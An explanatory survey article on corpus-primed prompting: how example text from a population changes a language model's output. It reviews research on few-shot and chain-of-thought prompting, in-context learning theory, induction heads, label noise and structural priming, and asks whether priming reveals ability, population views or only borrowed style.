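# Corpus-primed prompting: what example text from a population reveals about a language model, and what it only makes the model imitate

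## What corpus-primed prompting is, and how it differs from zero-shot and chain-of-thought prompting

Corpus-primed prompting means putting text by members of some population into a language model's prompt before the question or task under study. The population may be the users of a web forum, survey respondents, chess masters, or the students in one class. Their text is the priming text, and the group it comes from is the target population. A researcher who wants to know how a class would handle an exam question might paste in thirty of the students' old essays, add the question, and read what the model writes next.

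The literature has no single name for corpus-primed prompting, and each name in use implies an assumption about what the output is good for. Researchers who study opinions call it few-shot steering, or silicon sampling when model outputs stand in for answers from human respondents (though a silicon sample can also be based only on a description of each respondent). Others call it in-context conditioning, or style imitation when they are interested in the prose.

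### The basic terms

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe prompting as conditional generation, in which the model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and the probability of each token depends on all the text before it, including the prompt. The model samples its answer y to a question q from P(y | q) without priming, and from P(y | c, q) when priming text c is added. The model's weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, are the same in both cases, so any systematic difference between the two sets of answers comes from c.

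In-context learning is the usual name for a change in a model's output that comes from text in the prompt, with no change to the weights. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats it as a form of pattern completion. How examples act inside the network is a separate and less settled question.

A base model is trained only to predict text. A chat model is a base model trained further, on instructions paired with good responses and on human preferences, so that it answers as an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a prompt that asks for an English-to-French translation of a complaint about a hotel, which a base model may continue in English instead of translating. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* credits training on human preferences with much of current models' ability to do a task from an instruction alone.

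Elicitation is the search for prompts or extra training that make a model show an ability it has. A model that fails a problem under one wording may solve it under another, so a single prompt gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. Capability means what the model can do under the best elicitation anyone has found.

Style is the wording, syntax, punctuation, register and format of an output, which can all change without changing the answer. Substance is its claims, choices, reasoning and correctness. "The price is $27.00" and "27 bucks lol" differ only in style, while "27 bucks lol" and "26 bucks lol" differ only in substance. In practice, style can affect substance, because a terse style can leave out the working needed to reach a correct answer.

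### One question, five prompts

Some questions have one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. For example, a shop takes 25% off a $40 shirt, then another 10% off the reduced price. The first discount leaves $30 and the second leaves $27. Someone in a hurry adds the percentages, takes 35% off, and gets $26. In this example, the target population is the users of a homework forum, most of whom are about fifteen years old.

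Zero-shot prompting gives the task with no examples, so the prompt is the bare question:

> A shirt costs $40. The shop cuts the price by 25%, then takes another 10% off the reduced price. What does the shirt cost now?

A zero-shot prompt contains only the question. The model has to infer how long the answer should be, whether to show working, and whose voice to write in. A chat model defaults to answering as an assistant would.

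A persona prompt adds a description of who the model should answer as, without any text by that person:

> You are fifteen and you post on a homework forum. A shirt costs $40. The shop cuts the price by 25%, then takes another 10% off the reduced price. What does the shirt cost now?

Here the model must infer how fifteen-year-olds write, and which mistakes they make, from whatever its training text contained about them. The answer may resemble a stereotype more than anyone on the forum.

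Chain-of-thought prompting asks for intermediate reasoning before the answer, or demonstrates it. The shortest version adds one sentence:

> A shirt costs $40. The shop cuts the price by 25%, then takes another 10% off the reduced price. What does the shirt cost now? Let's think step by step.

A chain-of-thought instruction gives the model a procedure but no information about a writer. The model still has to work out the steps. A longer version puts worked examples before the question.

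Few-shot prompting gives worked input-output examples first:

> A bag costs $60. The shop cuts the price by 50%. What does the bag cost now? → $30
>
> A hat costs $20. The shop cuts the price by 10%, then takes off another $1. What does the hat cost now? → $17
>
> A shirt costs $40. The shop cuts the price by 25%, then takes another 10% off the reduced price. What does the shirt cost now? →

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the examples as providing a pattern that maps inputs to outputs. The examples show the format (a dollar sign and a number, with no explanation), and the model has to infer the rule that connects each question to its answer.

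The corpus-primed version, with three invented posts, looks like this:

> ok so turns out the bus driver doesnt count as a passenger. lost 2 marks for that
>
> does anyone actually use the textbook or just the videos
>
> dont round till the very end, learned that one the hard way lol
>
> A shirt costs $40. The shop cuts the price by 25%, then takes another 10% off the reduced price. What does the shirt cost now?

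The posts give the model a sample of the forum's writers, but no instruction, description of the forum or solved percentage problem. The model has to infer what the posts have in common, whether the question is another post in the thread, and how closely its answer should resemble the writers' posts. Perhaps it should copy only the missing apostrophes, or perhaps the carelessness too. The prompt doesn't specify how much to copy, and most of the disagreement about the technique is about this question.

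Few-shot and corpus-primed prompting can overlap, since every example has an author. Real answers from forum users to other percentage problems, for instance, would count as both. The difference is that a researcher picks few-shot examples because they are correct, but picks priming text because of who wrote it and keeps its errors.

Fine-tuning updates a model's weights by training it on further examples, typically thousands, and the change persists, whereas priming text affects the model only while it is in the prompt.

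### Three kinds of priming text

The three posts above show the population's spelling and tone and give some hints about age and schooling, but they don't mention discounts. If the model's answer changes after it processes them, it cannot have copied the new answer from the prompt.

A researcher can instead prompt the model with one person's answers to other questions. Suppose a student wrote that a 20% discount followed by another 20% discount is 40% off, and made the same mistake twice more. A model could pick up the student's rule from those answers and predict $26 for the shirt, even though the prompt doesn't include the student's answer to that question. The researcher could then check this prediction about the student against what the student wrote.

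The last option is to prime the model with other people's answers to the same question. The prompt might hold five forum replies about the shirt, four of them giving the correct answer, $27. If the model then writes $27, it may have done the arithmetic or repeated the most common number in the prompt, and the output looks the same either way. If four replies give $26 instead and the model answers wrongly, the posts may have lowered its performance, or it may have copied them. Leaked answers can distort any measurement of ability that uses priming text. They do less harm to a study of style, where the researcher may not care which number the model gives. For a question of opinion, where no answer is correct, the replies show the model the local distribution of views, which is what a silicon sample is supposed to predict.

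### Where few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting came from

The vocabulary dates from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues tested the model with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit in its context of 2,048 tokens, usually 10 to 100. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. On analogy questions from the old SAT college entrance exam, it rose from 53.7% to 59.1% and 65.2%. The gap between the settings tended to widen with model size. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its examples or recognises one from its training.

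The same paper contains an early corpus-primed prompt, though it doesn't use that term. When the researchers gave GPT-3 only the first sentence of a proposed news story, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and produced replies and follow-up tweets. So they put three earlier news articles in the prompt, followed by the title and subtitle of the story they wanted, and GPT-3 then reliably produced short articles that read like news. About 80 people in the United States tried to tell such articles from real ones and were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. With articles from a deliberately bad control model, they were right 86% of the time.

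The quiz does not isolate the effect of the three articles, because the control model was also far smaller and had extra randomness in its output. It does give an early example of a model imitating the style of news reports while inventing the content. Brown and colleagues point out that factual errors could reveal that an article was machine-written, because the model had no access to the events behind the headline.

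Few-shot prompting did less well on problems that need several steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added written-out working to each of eight examples and changed nothing else. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of PaLM 540B, a large Google base model, from 17.9% to 56.9%. Small models did not improve or got worse. An 8-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, another Google model, fell from 3.2% to 1.6%, and the smaller models tended to produce fluent working that made no sense.

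Wei and colleagues also tested which part of the reasoning mattered, using LaMDA 137B. The model scored 6.5% on GSM8K with ordinary examples and 14.3% with examples that included reasoning. It scored 6.4% when the examples led it to print a row of dots instead of reasoning, and 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer. So neither the extra tokens nor the mere presence of relevant text explains the gain.

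Wei and colleagues also varied who wrote the examples, which bears directly on priming. When two other annotators wrote their own reasoning for the same eight problems, LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6%. Examples by crowd workers with no background in machine learning gave about 12.6%, and a deliberately concise style gave 11.1%. All of these beat the 6.5% with ordinary examples, and Wei and colleagues concluded that the method does not depend on a particular linguistic style. That is fair for word problems, but on a task of tracking a coin through a series of flips, one annotator's examples brought the model to 99.6% and another's to 71.4%, against 50.0% with ordinary examples. Who wrote the examples could therefore matter a good deal, even among colleagues with the same aim.

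A few months later Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. Adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer beat plain zero-shot prompting by a wide margin on arithmetic, symbolic and other logical tasks. That sentence contains no method for solving the tasks, so the model must already have had the ability. Kojima drew the same conclusion and urged researchers to explore what zero-shot prompts can bring out before writing examples.

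### What later tests found

Some of these earlier findings no longer hold for newer models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested worked reasoning examples on open chat models, including the Qwen2.5 series up to 72 billion parameters and the LLaMA3 series up to 70 billion, using GSM8K and MATH, a set of 5,000 high-school competition problems. In the stronger models, prompts with examples rarely beat prompts without them. When they did, the margin was around 0.2 percentage points, which Cheng and colleagues attributed to noise. Their "zero-shot" prompt also told the model to reason step by step, so the study compared chain-of-thought prompting with and without examples.

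Part of the earlier advantage of examples came from a scoring fault. Common evaluation scripts for GSM8K took the last number in the output as the answer. Without examples, models often put the answer in a box and kept writing, so the script took the wrong number. In one case, the boxed answer was 6, which was correct, but the script took 12. Examples led the models to finish with the answer, which looked like better arithmetic. Once Cheng and colleagues fixed the script, the zero-shot prompt scored higher than the standard examples.

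They then damaged the examples, for instance by replacing half of the tokens with "XXX". Accuracy barely changed in most settings. Examples helped weaker or older models, including LLaMA2-7B and the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA3.2, even after the correction. Better examples, with answers by stronger models, sometimes slightly outperformed the zero-shot prompt but usually did not.

According to their appendix, LLaMA3.1-8B made almost the same number of errors on GSM8K with eight examples as with none, but many of the errors were on different problems. It failed 91 problems in both conditions, another 92 only without examples, and another 91 only with them. An irrelevant prefix might have changed the errors just as much, so this doesn't prove that the model used the examples. But it is a reason not to take a similar average as a sign that the examples had no effect.

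Instructions can also lower accuracy. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Khan (2025) tested three prompts without examples on GSM8K: the bare question, the question with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a "Sculpting" prompt with strict rules, including a ban on outside common sense. On 100 problems, GPT-4o scored 88%, 93% and 97%. On 1,317 problems, the model the paper calls GPT-5 scored 94.00%, 96.36% and 94.00%. The rules seemed to help the older model, but the newer one scored no higher with them than with the bare question, and lower than with a plain request for reasoning. Khan describes a version of the shirt problem where the model answered $30 under the rule-bound prompt. It stopped after the first discount, on the grounds that the question gave no dollar figure for the second.

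This is thin evidence. Khan ran each prompt once, and four problems separate the top two scores for GPT-4o. Under the step-by-step prompt, the paper counts 17 as a wrong answer for the next term of 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, but it looks right, since the gaps grow by one each time. The version label for GPT-5 is dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released a model under that name. The finding that step-by-step reasoning still added about two points on the full benchmark is plausible, but the theory of an "inversion" between model generations needs a better test.

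The most recent comparison, *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026), used far more examples. It gave GPT-4o-mini 100, 200 or 300 fixed examples on six tasks, with 200 test questions in each. The prompts asked for only the answer, without chain-of-thought. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | No examples | 100 | 200 | 300 |
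|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 54.5 | 62.5 | 60.5 | 58.5 |
| Spotting logical fallacies | 78.0 | 81.5 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| Following directions | 66.5 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| Yes/no questions on a passage | 90.0 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.0 |
| Social common sense | 77.5 | 78.0 | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| Checking facts | 80.5 | 81.5 | 86.5 | 85.5 |
| Average | 74.50 | 76.92 | 77.83 | 76.92 |

The examples raised the score by at most 3.3 points, about 40 questions out of 1,200, and going from 100 examples to 300 brought no further gain on average. Where the passage already contained the answer, examples lowered the score by a point or two. Choosing the five examples most similar to each question from a pool of 300 gave 78.33%, slightly better than any of the fixed sets. Krazius and colleagues found no significant differences, but they compared only the best setup on each task with the runner-up,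 so they did not test the difference between using examples and using none. They also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that was old by the time of the study.

The flat line from 100 to 300 fits what Jurafsky and Martin say about few-shot prompting. The first example tends to bring the largest gain, and even examples with wrong answers can help, because examples mainly show the model the task and the form the answer should take.

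None of these later tests chose examples for who wrote them, so they bear on corpus-primed prompting only indirectly. Still, they are a reason to require evidence before crediting examples with a correct answer. If a strong chat model gains little from correct worked solutions on school mathematics, then three forum posts probably deserve no credit when it prices the shirt at $27. If it answers $26 with the posts and $27 without them, the posts are the most likely cause of the error. The tests offer much less guidance on questions of taste or politics, where there are no correct answers and so no maximum score that the model could already be near.

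### Three readings of a primed answer

Suppose the model, given the forum posts, writes "27, the second discount comes off the 30 not the 40". This could be evidence of ability, meaning that the model can handle successive discounts and the posts were just one of the prompts that might have shown it. It could be evidence about the population, meaning that users of this forum would tend to get the question right, which a survey of them could disprove. Or it could be borrowed style, meaning that the model would have given the same answer without the posts, and they only changed its capitalization and punctuation.

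## How text in the prompt changes what a model writes

Under each of the three readings, we need to explain how forum posts about buses and textbooks could affect an answer about a shirt. The model may infer what kind of writer produced the prompt, copy patterns from the prompt, or compress it into an internal summary of the task, and one model could do all three. Inference describes which answers become more likely, and copying and compression are computations that might make them so.

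### Inferring the source of a text

Most documents keep the same subject, format and author from start to finish, so a model predicts the rest of a document better if it works out early what kind of document it is. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that in-context learning is the same inference applied to a prompt. In their example, the prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and ends with "Marie Curie was". Short biographies tend to give a name and then a nationality, so "Polish" becomes the likely next word.

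Xie and colleagues call the thing to be inferred a latent concept. In corpus-primed prompting, it is roughly the source of the text, meaning a certain kind of writer on a certain kind of site. The probability of an answer is then a sum over possible sources:

> P(y | c, q) = Σₛ P(y | s, c, q) × P(s | c, q)

As before, y is the answer, c the priming text and q the question, while s is one possible source. Σₛ means adding up over every source that the model can tell apart. P(y | s, c, q) is the probability of the answer if s is the source, and P(s | c, q) is the weight on s, the probability that s is the source given the prompt. (Xie and colleagues use an integral, because sources can vary continuously.) The weights follow from Bayes' rule:

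> P(s | c, q) ∝ P(s) × P(c, q | s)

P(s) is the prior probability of the source, which depends on how common it is in the training text. P(c, q | s) is the probability that this source would produce the prompt. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so each product must be divided by the sum of all the products to make the weights add up to 1. This formula can describe the model's outputs even if the model doesn't contain a list of sources.

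### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose there are only two sources, the homework forum and everything else, and the prior odds are 1 to 99 for the forum. If the forum is three times as likely as everything else to produce each post, each post multiplies the odds by 3. After one post the odds are 3 to 99, a probability of 3%. After four posts they are 81 to 99, or 45%, and after six they are 729 to 99, or 88%.

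If forum users answer $26 to the shirt question 40% of the time, and other sources do so 5% of the time, the model's probability of answering $26 is 21% after four posts and 36% after six. The posts shift weight towards a source that makes more mistakes, without changing how well the model can do arithmetic at its best.

The factor of 3 can be split into a factor of 2.5 from style, such as missing apostrophes, and a factor of 1.2 from substance, such as what the posts claim. Over six posts, style multiplies the odds by about 244 and substance by about 3. If a second forum were as common in the training text as the first, and its users wrote in the same style but held other opinions and made other mistakes, the posts would multiply its odds against text from neither forum by about 244. The weights would then be about 68% for the right forum, 23% for the second forum and 9% for the rest.

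So six posts that almost rule out ordinary text favour the right forum over its lookalike by only 3 to 1. If the lookalike were three times as common in the training text, the two would be equally likely. The output would sound like the target population but be as likely to give the other forum's opinions as theirs. Priming text with more substance, such as the students' answers to similar questions, would help.

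The multiplication also assumes that each post is independent evidence. Six replies to the same joke provide less evidence than six posts from different threads.

### What the theory needs

Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the model's prediction approaches the best possible one as the number of examples grows. The difficulty is that a prompt is a strange document. A real biography of Einstein goes on to his occupation, and a jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is unlikely in any biography, including the kind the model is supposed to infer. The proof therefore requires, for every rival source s:

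> Σⱼ KLⱼ(s* ‖ s) > ε_start + ε_join

Here s* is the source that the examples share, and j runs over the tokens of one example. KLⱼ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sources' predictions for token j differ. The two ε terms bound the error from the unnatural start of each example and from the separator between examples. Each example has to supply more evidence than these breaks in the text can cancel. Longer examples supply more evidence, which can come from any part of the text, including the questions.

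The test used small networks trained on artificial text from five sources. Each source was a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each step. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt, up to 64, and with their length. In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single source, when the transitions between tokens were random, and when the prompt came from a source absent from training.

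This last failure matters most for priming because it suggests that posts can only select a population the model already knows something about. Xie and colleagues mention that a model might avoid this failure if it learned syntax and meaning separately, since it might then handle a new combination of the two, such as a familiar style with unfamiliar content, but they did not test this.

The largest transformer in these experiments had 115 million parameters, and the training text was built to have distinct sources. Sources of real text are less distinct; a homework forum, for example, overlaps with many other sites. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes several extensions of the theory, including one that treats in-context learning as a form of topic modelling. The theory seems more useful for working out what a model could infer from a given piece of priming text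 than for describing what happens inside the model.

### Copying from earlier text

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, contain attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied pairs of heads that complete repeated patterns. Suppose a forum thread mentions a teacher called Mr Okafor, and later the word "Mr" comes up again. Treating each word as one token, the steps are:

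1. In an early layer, the first head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Okafor" now carries the information that "Mr" came before it.
2. In a later layer, at the second "Mr", the induction head finds the position that carries a match for "Mr", which is the position of "Okafor".
3. The induction head raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next.

When a token A appears again in a prompt, an induction head predicts the token B that followed it earlier ([A][B] … [A] → [B]). This rule works for any two tokens. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, which no model could have memorised.

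Literal copying can explain a repeated name or "lol", but it explains a tone of voice less well. Olsson and colleagues propose that similar circuits also do a fuzzy version of this copying, in which the earlier pair only resembles the current one. Such a circuit could carry a way of answering from one question to a similar one.

The evidence is strongest for small models. Across 34 transformers, induction heads appeared early in training, just as the models became sharply better at using context. Changing the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time shifted this improvement by the same amount, and disabling the heads in small models removed much of the benefit of context. Olsson and colleagues measured that benefit by comparing how well a model predicted the 500th token of a text with how well it predicted the 50th. This measures a broader ability than learning from a few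 examples. For large models, their evidence was mostly correlational, and they rated its strength as medium.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more direct test on artificial token sequences. Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, so some other mechanism may also contribute, at least in larger models. Disabling the same number of non-induction heads made little difference.

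Induction heads could explain why a model repeats "$26" from other people's replies in the prompt, but literal copying could not explain why its answer changes when the prompt contains posts about a bus driver.

### Compressing the examples into a task

A model could also reduce the examples to a summary and answer from the summary alone. After a few pairs such as "hot → cold" and "tall → short", some internal state may represent "give the opposite". Researchers call such a state, which is a list of numbers, a task vector or a function vector. To test for one, they record the state after a prompt with examples and insert it while the model processes a new word without examples. If the model then gives the opposite of the new word, the state contained the task.

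Unlike copying, this process no longer requires the examples once the vector exists. An instruction like "give the opposite" could plausibly fit into one vector, but a population's habits, errors and opinions are much harder to compress. A vector that held only "write casually and briefly" would be enough to make an answer sound right.

### How much the content of the examples matters

If examples mainly identify a task, errors in them should do little harm. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They used six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. In one condition they replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 on classification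 and 1.7 on multiple choice. Prompts with random labels still did better than prompts without examples.

Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection of text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four setups tested. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly, but had almost no effect when it predicted the input from the label. Dropping the pairing of inputs and labels removed most or all of the examples' benefit. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples help by showing the format, the possible answers and the kind of text to expect, and that the model mostly learned the link between input and answer in training.

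Text from a target population supplies this kind of information about format and register. These results suggest it could improve an answer without containing anything true about the question. However, Min and colleagues did not test free writing, and some large effects don't show up in their averages. For one model on a set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered the score by nearly 14 points.

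Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, revised the finding. They measured both accuracy and the probability that a model gave to the correct label, and tried every number of examples that fit in the prompt. Random labels almost always lowered that probability on tasks where the model could beat guessing. The largest model they tested, LLaMA-2 with 70 billion parameters, did worse with random labels on all nine tasks.

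They give several reasons for the disagreement. Accuracy can stay the same while a model becomes much less sure of its answer, and random labels do more harm as the number of examples rises past 16. Larger models also react more strongly to random labels, and only one of the models Min and colleagues used had more than 20 billion parameters. On some tasks, the earlier models' accuracy may have been too close to chance for wrong labels to matter.

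Kossen and colleagues also ran a test closer to corpus-primed prompting. They asked models to identify who had written each message in a private conversation between two of the paper's authors. The models could not have seen the messages in training, but LLaMA-2 models learned from labelled examples in the prompt to tell the two writers apart, and larger ones did it better. So a model can learn something new about particular people from a prompt. The test doesn't show whether the models relied on style or subject matter, because two people's messages usually differ in both.

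### Grammar that carries over from one sentence to the next

People who have just read or heard "the woman gave the book to the man" are more likely to use the same construction in their next sentence, and less likely to write "gave the man the book". Psychologists call this structural priming. Both sentences describe the same event, so a model that switches between the constructions changes only its style.

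Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, measured the effect by comparing the probability of one sentence in two contexts:

> priming effect = log P(T | M) − log P(T | N)

T is the target sentence, such as "The guest threw the pot to the lady". M is an earlier sentence with the matching construction, such as "A teacher cooked a chicken for a worker". N has the same content as M in the other construction, "A teacher cooked a worker a chicken". M and T share no words, so ordinary copying can't raise the score. A positive result means the matching construction made the target more probable.

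The main test used GPT-2 Large, a small model by present standards. The matching context gave the target a higher probability in 60.5% of cases for active sentences, 81.0% for passives, 65.4% for the "to" or "for" form, and 72.1% for the form with two objects in a row, compared with about 50% expected without priming. Repeated words made the effect much stronger. Nonsense sentences such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate" weakened it, and for two of the four constructions it disappeared or reversed, so the model's handling of grammar was not independent of meaning.

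A sentence can become more probable and still almost never appear in the output. In *Patterns of Priming in Production* (September 2026), Pucci, Li and Sinclair gave seven base models, with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters, a first sentence and the beginning of a second, such as "The student sent the". Each model then completed the second sentence freely. The table gives the percentage of completions that used each construction, as a simple average of the seven models' rates.

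| Text before the unfinished sentence | "gave the book to the man" | "gave the man the book" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| A sentence with neither construction | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| An unrelated sentence with the other construction | 19.9 | 4.3 |
| An unrelated sentence with the same construction | 27.3 | 9.0 |
| The same construction, and the unfinished sentence repeats a noun | 33.3 | 21.2 |

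One sentence with the "to" form tripled the rate of that form, but one with the other construction also doubled it. More than half of the increase therefore came from something both constructions share, perhaps the idea of someone giving something to someone. The gap between the third and fourth rows is the fairest measure of grammatical priming. It is about 7 points for the "to" form and 5 for the other.

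Pucci and colleagues report effect sizes as Cohen's h, which measures how far apart two percentages are. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Compared with no context, h ranged across the models from 0.38 to 0.57 for the "to" form and from 0.15 to 0.47 for the two-object form. Compared with the other construction, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.26 for the "to" form and from 0.12 to 0.28 for the two-object form. These effects are small but statistically significant in every model.

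Primed completions also shared more words with the first sentence than other completions did. Some of that overlap is unavoidable, because a completion with the "to" form has to contain "to", and so does the sentence that primed it.

An automatic classifier labelled the completions, and its labels are a weak point. In a check against human labels for one model, only half of the sentences it marked as the "to" form had that form. The researchers also labelled 2,700 completions from three models by hand. There, unrelated sentences mostly shifted the completions in the expected direction, but only one comparison was statistically reliable. After a "to" sentence, Phi-2 used the "to" form 22% of the time, compared with 6% with no context. The larger, automatically labelled sample probably shows the right direction, but its exact effect sizes are less reliable.

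Both studies show that one sentence can affect the form of the next without any instruction to imitate it. They don't measure whether a model's wording converges with a partner's over a conversation, or whether opinions carry over in the same way. Pucci and colleagues also didn't test chat models, whose further training may change the effect.

### When prior knowledge outweighs the examples

Examples in a prompt sometimes fail to shift a model's existing expectations about how people judge things. *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues, 2024) tested this on subjective tasks, where reasonable people disagree. Six models labelled short texts for emotions such as anger and joy, or for moral concerns such as loyalty and authority. The human annotators' decisions counted as the correct answers. Some prompts contained only labelled examples, and others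 also had reasoning written by an expert.

The researchers shuffled the examples, pairing each text with labels and reasoning from other texts, to find out what a model would predict without useful evidence. The larger models' predictions after correctly matched examples were closer to their predictions after shuffled examples than to the annotators' labels. Adding the expert's reasoning helped the smallest model on emotions but did little for the best models. The paper also summarises an earlier study that used examples alone and found the same dependence on prior knowledge in emotion recognition.

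Some of this resemblance is expected, since both sets of predictions come from the same model. Each task also had only 100 test texts, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. But the result casts doubt on the idea that a few dozen examples will make a model judge as a particular group would. This problem was hard to detect from the reasoning the models wrote. When the examples were shuffled, annotators still rated GPT-4o mini's reasoning as reasonable for 81% of the texts about morality and 89% of those about emotion.

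The inference account can explain a strong pull from prior knowledge. If the prior odds for the forum are 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 99, six posts raise its probability to only 7%, and it takes nine to pass 50%. In this simple version, enough posts will overcome any nonzero prior. But when Kossen and colleagues gave models examples that contradicted what they expected from training, for instance by changing what the labels meant, performance improved for a while and then levelled off, and extra instructions didn't fix it. Either the models gave the new rule a probability of practically zero, or they were not doing full Bayesian inference.

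### More examples, mixed populations and order

The accounts make different predictions about adding examples. Under inference, the effect should follow an S-shaped curve, with the output changing little at first, then rapidly, then hardly at all. Under copying, each added example should help to the extent that it resembles the text to be written. Under compression, gains should stop once the task is clear, perhaps after a handful of examples. The results of Min and colleagues fit this last prediction, since accuracy barely rose beyond eight examples. But Kossen and colleagues found that the probability of the correct label kept improving after accuracy levelled off, so a model can keep learning from added examples even when its accuracy is flat.

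Sinclair and colleagues found that structural priming grew steadily as the number of matching sentences increased from one to five. They compared each group of matching sentences with a single non-matching one, so some of the growth may come from having more text.

A prompt might mix posts by fifteen-year-olds with posts by retired accountants. If the model infers a single source, some answers should sound like a teenager and others like an accountant, unless it has learned about a site where both groups post, which would then best explain the prompt. If the model copies, it would favour the post that most resembles the question, so an accountant's remark about discounts could determine the answer's wording. If the model compresses the posts into a summary, it could blend the groups into a voice that belongs to neither. Averaging many answers would not distinguish these possibilities, so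 a researcher would have to read the answers one by one.

The order of the examples in a prompt matters a good deal. When Xie and colleagues put the same four examples in all 24 possible orders, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points, even in networks trained on text that suited their theory. Kossen and colleagues changed the rule partway through the examples and found that models relied more on the examples closest to the question. Structural priming also weakened when Sinclair and colleagues put unrelated sentences between the prime and the target. Under the simplest form of inference, order should make no difference, because multiplying the same numbers in a different order gives the same product. Copying and compression allow for order effects but don't determine their size. If the same student's essay comes last in every prompt, the output may reflect that student more than the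 class.

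## The view that priming text draws out abilities the model already has

Suppose a model answers $26 when asked the shirt question alone, but $27 when the question follows six forum posts about buses and textbooks. The posts don't mention discounts, so the model can't have learned how to handle successive discounts from them. On the elicitation view, it could already do the calculation, and the posts happened to create a context in which it did.

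### The argument

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that the examples in a GPT-3 prompt often just locate a task the model learned in training, rather than teach the model a new one. A handful of translated sentence pairs can't teach French, so the vocabulary and grammar must already be in the weights. The pairs only show that the text is a translation exercise. A good description of the task, or a familiar scene such as a teacher talking to a student, might do that equally well.

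This also explains how a model can fail at something it can do. A base model predicts how a text would continue, and different people could continue a vague prompt in many ways. If most of those continuations don't involve the task, the model will usually do something else.

Gwern Branwen, an essayist whose experiments with GPT-3 Reynolds and McDonell cite, drew the consequence for testing: a sample of a model's output can prove that the model knows something, but it can't prove that the model doesn't. The whole argument goes roughly like this:

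1. Training on a huge amount of human writing gives a model many abilities, and no single prompt brings out all of them.
2. The prompt affects which of these abilities the model uses.
3. If the prompt supplies neither the answer nor the method, reliably correct output must come from something in the weights.
4. So good results after priming show that the model already had the ability, while bad results show only that this prompt didn't bring it out.

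Step 3 is the most disputed, because a prompt can supply more than it seems to. The word "reliably" matters too, since a single answer of $27 could be a lucky guess.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, offer definitions that help here. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability itself. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. Any score is still only a lower bound, because an untried prompt might beat it. (The best of several scores is also partly luck, so the winning prompt needs a second test on new questions.)

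This makes the view hard to refute, since its defenders can always suppose that a better prompt exists. Failures are still evidence against a hidden ability, and the evidence is strong if the model fails under many different prompts and again after fine-tuning.

### A translation test

Reynolds and McDonell tested their idea on French-to-English translation with two versions of GPT-3, Babbage and Curie. They compared OpenAI's original prompt format with a plainer one that contained only "French: [sentence]" followed by "English:". A third prompt said that a masterful translator was about to translate the phrase flawlessly. The table gives the BLEU scores for Curie, the larger model. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

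| Prompt format | No examples | 1 example | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Language names and colons | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 32.9 | not tested | not tested |

Most of Curie's apparent learning from examples in OpenAI's format came from making the task clear. A prompt with two colons and no examples raised its score more than ten examples in OpenAI's format did, and adding ten examples to the colon prompt gained only 0.1 points.

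The evidence is too limited to fully support the argument. On Babbage, the colons alone scored 23.5, OpenAI's format with ten examples scored 25.1, and the translator prompt scored 26.5. OpenAI had reported 38.3 for a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 with 64 examples, higher than any score in the table. Reynolds and McDonell couldn't repeat that test, and they tried only one language pair.

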